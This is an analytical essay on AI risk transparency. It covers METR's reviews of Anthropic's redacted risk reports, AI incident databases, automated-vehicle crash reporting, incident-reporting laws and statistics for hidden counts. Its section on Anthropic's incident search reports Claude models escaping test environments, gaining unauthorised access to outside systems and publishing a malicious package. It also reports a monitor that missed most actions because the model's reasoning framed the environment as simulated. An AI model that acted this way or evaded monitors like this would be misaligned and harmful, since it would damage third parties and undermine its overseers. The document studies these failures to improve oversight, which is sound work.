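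Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read Anthropic's internal version, including examples the company had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk "low", but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A risk that is low because models have limited abilities will rise as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

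Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But even a security rule applied in good faith can distort a report much as selective disclosure does, because failures usually reveal more to an attacker than successes do. Suppose a company's monitoring catches 16 of 20 test cases of misbehaviour, and the company redacts the four misses because each one exposes a gap. Readers then see only the 16 cases that were caught. The company could avoid this by publishing the count of 16 out of 20 and withholding only the descriptions of the four misses.

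The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they could see what Anthropic had cut from the public version but had little chance of finding anything it had left out of both. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the public version, Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by how many problems Anthropic had disclosed, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The October review only partly supports that assumption, because the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse.

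### An assessment with most of its evidence removed

METR had far more access for its November study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself.

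Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the result. In exchange, METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

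The main evidence that readers can still examine is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate relies partly on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7. METR's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

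METR's overall judgment, which also draws on the redacted evidence, was about 2, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. That range is almost as wide as the one from the index alone, so the redacted evidence seems to have narrowed the estimate of the overall rate only a little. The comparison is rough, because the index range comes from rerunning an analysis and METR's range is an informal judgment.

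The redactions probably matter more for what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. Cotra points out that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration. METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. Readers therefore have less evidence about what will happen in 2027 than about what happened in 2026.

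Redaction can also make weak evidence look more important than it is. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since researchers can save hours on each experiment and still have to wait for computing power. Readers can see the poll result but not the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress.

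Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was free to publish. He may be right, but METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. METR's team was also not unanimous on the factor of 2. Other experts who saw the same evidence might have reached a different estimate, which makes the redactions more harmful.

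### Anthropic's reasons

According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. Anthropic had already explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Its solution was to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

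Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that Brinsa cites from the Associated Press, he defended them on the grounds that rivals could use the commercially sensitive material to speed up their own research.

This argument supports hiding methods more than it supports hiding totals. A rival could copy a training technique but can't do much with the number 1.97, and if faster AI development is dangerous, the public also has an interest in keeping the technique secret. Anthropic could have redacted that figure from METR's November review and evidently didn't, so it is hard to see why the August report could not have said "close to 2". The company may have worried in August that investors, regulators or competitors would overreact to an uncertain estimate, but a range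 would have addressed that concern better than a limit.

Commercial sensitivity also doesn't explain every omission. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. Readers know about the omission only because METR mentioned it separately.

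### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust against efforts to detect and stop them.

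Each company approved which of its non-public information could appear, but none had the right to approve the report as a whole. METR discloses that a company could leave at any point before approving its information, without any announcement. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Arena's rule similarly let developers withdraw unreleased models, but here a whole company could withdraw.

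Companies could also redact or anonymize their information, and METR told readers only when it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A number of details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR made the claims anyway, so the redactions probably usually made the report less persuasive rather than changing its conclusions. But small redactions can add up. Suppose a company removes ten independent details, each of which would raise a reader's odds that something is wrong by 10%. Together they would multiply the odds by 2.6, yet an evaluator considering each one separately might not think any of them worth mentioning.

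METR also tried to avoid obvious comparisons between the companies. If the four companies monitored 95%, 90%, 85% and 30% of their agents' activity, an average of 75% would describe none of them well, and readers would not know which one had to improve. This concession may have been necessary to get four competitors into one study, and a ranking based on a first attempt could easily have been unfair. But the concession also removes much of the pressure a bad result would put on a particular company.

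The three arrangements gave companies different powers and readers different information:

| | What a company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact or anonymize its own non-public information, or leave unannounced | Which redactions it considered highly relevant |
| Misalignment review, October | Redact any part or veto publication | Anthropic redacted nothing |
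| Acceleration assessment, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, with a list of the gaps |

A company's formal powers are a poor guide to how much is missing. Anthropic had the most control over the October review and removed nothing, perhaps because the reviewers had already kept sensitive details out, but it removed a great deal in November, when it had less control. The redaction statements at the top of METR's reviews are useful because they show how the company used its powers. Like a list of the benchmarks a developer has run, they reveal the existence of evidence that readers would otherwise not know about.

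### When an outside reader can repair a redaction

Outside readers can largely correct for a redaction if someone can state its effect on the conclusion without revealing the secret. METR could report that one indicator implied 1.97 without publishing the data behind it, and that the monitoring looked weaker without describing how to evade it. From METR's two reviews, the public knows roughly which way the August report was misleading on both points, and by how much on the first.

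To assess redactions, a reader has to know both what the public will see and what is missing. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could compare them. In its review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again used a non-public version of Anthropic's report, along with its own measurements of the model.

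Independent evidence of this kind can matter as much as access. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. Part of it was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also relied on its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated research in an important field. Other researchers could assess much of this additional evidence themselves. In November, by contrast, METR relied heavily on data that only Anthropic could provide, about models that outsiders could not test.

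Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, distinguishes trusting an evaluator's honesty from trusting its judgment. She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but argues that evaluators should publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views on difficult scientific questions. She argues that this would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

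By this test, readers need to trust little more than METR's honesty and arithmetic to accept the 1.97 figure. To accept that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, they also need to trust METR's judgment, because it had to weigh ambiguous evidence that the public can't see. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR also has reasons to be careful with the companies it studies. Those companies, not the public, decide whether to invite it back, and according to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible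 nor very relevant. METR disclosed all of this, and none of it suggests that its conclusions are wrong.

A second evaluator could reduce this dependence without exposing any secrets. If two teams separately read the redacted evidence and one attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and the other 40%, readers would learn how much the answer depended on judgment. Agreement would be more reassuring if the teams had different backgrounds and didn't rely on the same company for work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, though it has not announced plans for two teams to assess the same evidence separately. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report from Anthropic, which would let people read the evidence without needing the company's permission.

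## What incident databases count and leave out

A risk report deals with harm that AI could cause, while an incident database lists cases in which somebody has alleged that AI caused harm. Before an event is listed, somebody has to notice it and a journalist or company has to report it. The event also has to meet the database's definition of harm, and an editor has to accept the report and decide whether it describes a new event or one already listed. The number of entries therefore depends on these steps as well as on the amount of harm.

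Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events in a year:

| Step | Share that passes | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices that AI was involved | 50% | 500 |
| The harm meets the definition | 60% | 300 |
| The press covers it | 20% | 60 |
| Editors accept the report | 80% | 48 |

If newspapers become more interested in AI and cover 30% of the events instead of 20%, the database will have 72 entries instead of 48, a rise of 50% with no change in harm. If the share of events that passes grows by a tenth at each of the four steps, the count rises by 46%, because the increases multiply (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). Merging events can lower the count. If 12 of the 48 events belong to one scam campaign and the editors list the campaign once, the database will have 37 entries.

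### The AI Incident Database

Volunteers, researchers and journalists can submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide what to include. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules, dated 1 October. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

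The harm doesn't have to be severe. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, but a chatbot outage that merely annoys thousands of users normally doesn't. Editors also leave out benchmark failures and model errors that occur only in testing, unless they have real consequences.

An event counts as near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. A manufacturer that installs a reliable automatic shutdown could cut its incident count even if its robots malfunction as often as before. The lower count may be a fair reward for a better safeguard, but readers can no longer tell from it how often the safeguard is needed.

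In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed new categories in response to a backlog of submissions that didn't meet the criteria for incidents. An "issue" is a hazard that has not yet led to a known harmful event. A "variant" is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. Editors can list repeated, near-identical failures as variants instead of new incidents, so the incident count may barely rise as a common problem spreads.

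Editors add later coverage, lawsuits and official investigations to the incident's existing entry. In 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents supported by over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Counting reports instead of incidents would have given a total about four times as high.

### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger and mostly automated collection, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could cause harm), and unrelated events.

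The OECD's models examine about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep around ten, although the same document elsewhere gives an average of 30. Because so few events qualify, wrongly accepting even 0.5% of the other 990 would add about five false entries a day to the ten real ones. The OECD reduces this risk by having the models classify the individual articles as well as the event summaries.

The monitor can also count one event twice. It collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that articles published later are likely to be misclassified as a separate event. If a family sues a chatbot company six months after a death, the lawsuit could become a new entry in the monitor, while AIID's editors would add it to the existing entry for the death.

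Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives recent counts for both:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | News, court filings, company disclosures and other public documents | News articles |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Later reports of an event | Added to the existing entry | May become a new entry after four days |
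| Recent count | 362 in 2025 | 326 a month, averaged over the six months to January 2026 |

The monitor therefore finds about 11 times as many incidents a month. Its count peaked at 435 in January 2026. Neither figure is an estimate of total harm, and both databases probably omit events inside private organisations and events that only local media cover.

A change of method can also affect the trend. The OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier records with the new method. Until it finishes, a trend that spans that date may partly reflect the change in method.

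### The rise from 233 incidents to 362

The most widely quoted figure in the AI Index is a rise in AIID's count from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, or 55%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase of 129, because the difference between two counts of this size would typically vary by about 24 if incidents were independent. The cause could be a change in the amount of harm, the amount of AI use, the press coverage or the editors' work.

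*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) is AIID's own account of the 148 incidents it added from May to July 2026, which brought its numbering up to 1618. Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards, and at least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and shouldn't be read as measures of how often harm occurred.

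Many of the added incidents were also old. Of the first 122 of the 148 additions, 47 have incident dates before 2026, including 37 from 2025. Those 37 alone would raise the AI Index's 2025 figure from 362 to 399. The AI Index notes that totals for past years keep changing, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) gives the same warning about an earlier version of the series.

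These late additions don't necessarily exaggerate the rise. The previous year's AI Index had already reported 233 incidents for 2024, so the comparison apparently uses an early count for both years. An updated count for 2024 would include an extra year of late additions, so comparing it with an early count for 2025 would make the rise look too small.

The figure shows that AIID's editors recorded over 50% more incidents for 2025 than for 2024, not that AI became more dangerous to use. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, for example, recorded incidents per use would have fallen by 22%. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without a measure of how much people used the systems.

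The OECD's monitor has recorded more incidents over time, but they have remained a stable share of the AI-related events it detects. This could be because the press simply wrote more about AI, or because AI use, news coverage and harm all grew together.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. A theme's share can fall even when its number of incidents rises. If privacy incidents went from 30 out of 100 to 45 out of 300, for example, their share would halve while their number rose by half.

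### Crash reports for automated vehicles

American rules on automated vehicles require companies to report crashes themselves, so the reports don't pass through the press or editors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the first version of this order in June 2021. Until then, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the agency's timely information about these crashes was limited and inconsistent between manufacturers.

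The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving, at least under certain conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate but which a human must supervise throughout. Companies report a crash if either kind of system was on, or someone tried to turn it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.

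NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the thresholds from 16 June 2025:

| | Before | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor crash, automated driving | Report any property damage or injury | Report damage above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Vehicle towed away, no other trigger, Level 2 | Report | No report |
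| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One report, unless another company has materially different information |

A crash involving either kind of vehicle still triggers a report if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a tow-away also triggers a report.

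The $1,000 threshold mainly removes small collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one. Suppose robotaxis have 100 minor crashes a year. In 40 of them the robotaxi strikes something, and in the other 60 another vehicle strikes the robotaxi, with 30 of those 60 causing $1,000 or less in damage. Companies would have reported all 100 crashes under the old rule but would report only 70 under the new one. Crashes would seem to fall by 30%, and the share in which the robotaxi struck something would rise from 40% to 57%, even though the crashes themselves hadn't changed.

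Ending duplicate reports makes the improvement look larger. If two companies had both reported the same 20 of the original 100 crashes, the old files would contain 120 reports, and the drop to 70 would be 42%. NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies reported the same crash.

### NHTSA's reasons for the change

NHTSA says in the order that the revisions keep the safety benefits of reporting "while reducing unnecessary burdens". Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said that companies would "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). According to a Federal Register notice, the agency also no longer requires companies to file a monthly report when they have no crashes to report, or to update old reports at fixed intervals when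 nothing has changed.

The change was part of a wider policy to encourage the industry. Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as one of the first two actions under a new federal framework for automated vehicles. The other extended an exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States. Some had speculated that the new administration would repeal the order altogether, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

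The order is mainly meant to help NHTSA find crashes that might reveal a defect, and the reasons for the amendment are stronger for that purpose than for statistics. A car that gently bumps a stationary robotaxi seldom reveals a defect, unless the robotaxi contributed to the collision by braking suddenly. Companies also spend time on duplicate and empty reports that give investigators little information. But researchers need a stable definition to measure whether automated vehicles are getting safer, and the amendment changed the definition in mid-2025, breaking the data series.

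NHTSA keeps the earlier files in a separate archive, which should discourage people from joining the two series carelessly. Removing the newly exempt crashes from the old data may be difficult, because companies didn't have to estimate whether damage exceeded $1,000. A safer comparison would count each crash once and include only those with a death, a hospital visit or an inflated airbag, which companies had to report under both versions.

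### Confidential narratives and missing mileage

NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three parts of a crash report: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, which is a written account of the crash. NHTSA considers the other details too widely available from police and public crash databases to be confidential. A company must mark the specific words it wants withheld and must justify the request, which the agency can refuse.

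The narrative is often the most useful part of a crash report. Other fields might record that a robotaxi was moving forward and had damage to its front, which could mean that it hit a parked truck or that a truck reversed into it. In 2025 Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes as confidential, while Waymo generally published its own, so readers could judge who seemed to be at fault much more easily in Waymo's crashes. Readers can't infer much from this difference about which company's vehicles drive better.

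The order also requires companies to report crashes but not the total distance their vehicles drive. If one company has 60 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 in 1 million, the first has six times as many crashes but less than a third of the crash rate. Companies can publish their own mileage, but it has to cover the same vehicles, roads and period as the crashes. A company with no crashes has shown little about its safety if its vehicles have driven only a short distance.

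Comparisons between companies are also affected by how each one learns of crashes. A manufacturer must report a crash after receiving information about it from any source, including a customer complaint, a lawsuit or the vehicle itself. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for drivers to complain. This matters most for driver assistance in privately owned cars, since a robotaxi operator will usually notice when one of its vehicles crashes.

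Comparing robotaxis with driver-assistance systems is even harder. A robotaxi company must report a crash that causes $1,500 of damage and no injuries, while a manufacturer of Level 2 systems does not have to. The robotaxi company could file far more reports even if both had the same crash rate.

### Anthropic's search for past incidents

Some AI incidents cause no damage that an outsider notices. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity tests for incidents like one OpenAI had disclosed, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In these, Claude models reached the open internet through a configuration mistake and gained unauthorized access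 to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic contacted two of them before publishing, and neither had noticed the access.

A database that relied on reports from victims or the press would have recorded none of these three incidents. A chart by date of disclosure would show a sudden rise in July, although the earliest incident occurred in April.

Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts (the records of what a model did in each run), and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. One transcript in the set showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, which brought the total to four incidents.

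Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The number of incidents depends on how Anthropic groups events. The four incidents involved seven runs, because Anthropic counted four runs of one test that attacked the same company as one incident. In another incident, 15 real systems installed a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 had published. Counting runs or affected systems would give a higher total for the same events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also discusses an incident at the UK AI Security Institute that isn't among the four.

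In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way. A database of alignment failures might have left out the original three incidents in July and included them all after the investigation.

### Coverage and detection

To interpret a count from a search like this, readers need to know how much of the record the company searched and what share of the incidents there it would have detected. If the searched part resembles the rest,

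estimated total = incidents found / (coverage × detection rate)

Suppose one company searches 80% of its transcripts, detects half of the incidents in them and finds four. Its estimated total is 4 / (0.8 × 0.5), or ten. Another company with the same detection rate searches 10% of its transcripts and finds one, so its estimated total is 20. The second company reports fewer incidents but probably has more, although an estimate based on a single incident is very rough.

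The number of transcripts alone is a poor measure of coverage. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 24,000. After the wider search, the known total was seven in about 481 million, or one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because Anthropic added millions of transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible. Neither rate is an estimate of how often Claude attacks real systems when it has internet access and believes that it is in a simulation. The denominator for that estimate should be the number of comparable cybersecurity runs that really had access.

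The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. With a detection rate of 47%, it would have found all four only about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher. But even at 47%, it could easily have missed several others. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, since Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

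In another experiment in the same report, Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A different system searched the 481 million transcripts, but if it has a similar weakness, it would miss the incidents in which a model argued most convincingly that its actions weren't dangerous.

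Anthropic could test the search by hiding made-up incidents of several kinds among real transcripts and publishing the share that the search found. If it found 45 of 50, the measured detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 96%. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation, which may find cases that the company's own methods missed.

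### Legal duties in California and the European Union

Two laws now require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, but the public will see little of what they file.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the amount of computing used in training, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four kinds of event:

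- somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, such as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage, results in harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

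By Anthropic's account, none of its four incidents clearly qualifies as a critical safety incident. Nobody reported an injury, the damage was far below the catastrophic level, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade its oversight. California's first annual report could list none for a year in which AI models repeatedly broke into real companies' systems. The threshold may suit an emergency agency, which needs to know about disasters, but it leaves out most of the smaller failures that could give early warning of one.

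The individual filings are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will see only the anonymised totals in the office's yearly report. The totals may also leave out details that would let one company work out another's figures. A rise from two incidents to five could mean that models had become more dangerous, or that one company had started searching its transcripts. The office could help readers tell the difference by publishing how many developers filed reports and how they found the incidents.

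The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. An intrusion that exposed personal data could count as a breach of those obligations even if nobody was injured.

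Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, must report to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone may have died because of the system. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

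The Act creates no public register of these incidents, and its confidentiality rules protect trade secrets in what companies submit. Journalists and the public databases may therefore remain the main source for individual cases, even when a regulator has a fuller account. If the authorities publish totals, readers will need to know which reporting duties were in force during each period, because the count would rise when a new group of companies started to file, even if there were no more incidents than before.

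## Reporting small samples without hiding them

If a result's only problem is noise, the publisher can print it with a confidence interval. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%.

Printing every count removes the upward bias of a small-count rule, because readers also see the low counts. In the earlier red-team example, the average over all 20 categories would return to about 0.8%. Readers who look only at the worst category will still tend to overestimate its failure rate, because the highest of 20 noisy rates is usually high partly by chance.

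ISED adds that a second model with a score of 87 may be no better than the first, because the two intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap even when the gap between two scores is unlikely to be luck, as with the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B on Arena. A publisher that wants readers to compare two models should therefore give an interval for the difference between their scores.

### Labelling the gaps

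Some results have to stay out of the table, and others don't exist. The developer in the earlier example, which used the same dash for a secret result, a thin one and a missing test, could have published this instead:

| Kind of request | Failures / prompts | Failure rate (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0 / 1,000 | 0% (0% to 0.4%) | Tested |
| Malware | Withheld / 1,000 | Withheld | Tested, hidden for security |
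| Stalking | 1 / 8 | 12.5% (2% to 47%) | Tested, very imprecise |
| Election deception | None | None | Not tested |

The labels keep readers from mistaking the untested category for a pass. They don't show how bad the malware result was, but readers can see that a result exists and ask about it. Arena's "preliminary" marks and METR's redaction statements serve a similar purpose.

In a larger table, the publisher should also state how much it has hidden, both as a share of the cells and as a share of the events. The two can be very different. In *The Association Between the “Big Five” Personality Traits and Fatal Opioid Overdose*, the 2014 data lacked figures for 81% of counties but only 16% of deaths. A researcher who wants the national total has lost fairly little, while one who wants to compare rural counties has lost almost everything. (If only one cell is hidden, giving its share of the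 events reveals it.)

Best-case and worst-case totals stop readers from treating blanks as zeros. They need no assumptions about the hidden counts, but the range between them is often too wide to show whether a model has improved, as in the red-team example.

### Fixing the comparison and the rules

To show a trend, the publisher can report the change for a fixed set of groups, so that groups entering or leaving the report don't affect it. The publisher shouldn't choose the set based on the results, because groups picked for their high failure counts will tend to improve by chance. A fixed set can also become unrepresentative as people use the model in new ways, so the publisher needs to report the current full set too.

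The scoring has to stay fixed as well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for all results that will be compared, but allows prompts to vary if the aim is to find the best each model can do. If a developer replaces a grader that catches 60% of failures with one that catches 90%, the measured failure rate will rise by half with no change in the model. The developer could avoid this by running the new grader on the old answers.

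To prevent selective disclosure, a developer can decide before it sees any results what it will publish. This is difficult because testers often have to adjust their prompts after a first attempt fails for a trivial reason. The Network advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They could also make the adjustments on a set of practice questions and keep the remaining questions for a final test that they will publish whatever the results.

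A rule set in advance can still be a bad one. Arkansas fixed its threshold of ten long before anyone counted this year's cases, yet the visible rates are too high. Outsiders also need a way to check that the developer followed its plan, such as a copy of the plan filed with another organisation before the test.

### Using a hidden count as evidence

Researchers usually can't change how somebody else publishes a table. If a blank means "one to nine", though, it is censored data, and a researcher can use that range without guessing the count. Many instead drop the hidden counts, as in *Trends and Disparities in Aspiration Pneumonitis Mortality With Co‐Listed Stroke*, or fill in a guess.

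The method relies on the likelihood, which is the probability of getting the observed data if the true rate had a particular value. With the Poisson distribution and an expected count of λ, a visible count of x contributes P(X = x). A hidden count contributes the probability of any value from one to nine:

P(1 ≤ X ≤ 9) = P(X = 1) + P(X = 2) + … + P(X = 9)

The researcher multiplies the contributions from all the cells and finds the λ that makes the product largest. If the groups differ in size, λ for each one is its number of trials times a shared rate. For WONDER tables published while the system also hid zeros, the sum has to start at zero.

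Suppose the red-team report shows six categories with 69 failures in total and hides 14 categories with one to nine failures each. If λ, the expected number of failures per category, were 5, the six visible counts would be very unlikely, and if it were 12, 14 categories would be very unlikely to fall below ten. The likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of the visible and hidden results, peaks when λ is about 8.1, a failure rate of 0.81%, close to the true 0.8%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.66% to 0.96%, only about a fifth wider than if the developer had published all 20 counts.

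This method works so well partly because every category in the example has the same true rate. If half the categories had a rate of 0.4% and the other half 1.6%, the same calculation would typically give about 1.2%, when the true average is 1.0%. A better model would let the rates vary between categories. The method also has little information to use when every count is hidden. If all 20 are hidden, the likelihood peaks at 4.1 failures per category whether the counts are mostly twos or mostly sixes.

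Real data need more elaborate models. Kao, Tutwiler and colleagues (2023), in *Better data for decision-making through Bayesian imputation*, estimated hidden COVID-19 deaths for 3,138 American counties by age and quarter. Their model had to allow for the many true zeros among people under 50, in rural counties and in early 2020.

### Three methods on the 1980 deaths

In the test on 1980 heart-disease deaths, Quick compared the practice of filling blanks from state averages with two statistical models.

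A state's average death rate mostly reflects its populous counties, so using it to fill in the blank for a sparsely populated county with few deaths gives that county a largely urban rate. This is probably why many rural counties in the upper Midwest looked worse on the resulting map than they were. The method also treats guesses as real counts and gives no measure of uncertainty.

One of the models blends each county's own data with the state average. Quick gave the state average the weight of about eight deaths, so the estimate for a county with 80 deaths depends mostly on its own figures. The other, a spatial model, pulls each county's estimate towards those of its neighbours instead of the state average. It also links the age groups, so that the many deaths among people over 75 help estimate the rate for people under 45. Both models treat a hidden count as unknown but below ten.

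The spatial model's age-adjusted rates had the weakest correlation with the real ones, at 0.65, compared with 0.73 for state-average filling and 0.74 for the blend. Quick nevertheless recommends considering spatial models, mainly because of the deviance information criterion, which adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of how badly the model fits. Lower scores are better, and the spatial model scored 67,568 against the blend's 74,533. It fitted the data slightly less closely than the blend but used the equivalent of 2,307 adjustable numbers instead of 10,785. Its estimates were also more precise.

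The lower correlation may not be a fault, because the "real" rates came from a single year and included a lot of chance variation, which a smoothing method will match less well. For the same reason, the comparison can't show that the smoother map was closer to people's underlying risk. For the hidden cells alone, the spatial model did worse than the blend in all four age groups from 55 upwards, although neither did well. A more convincing test would compare each method's estimates with the same counties' deaths in the years before and after 1980.

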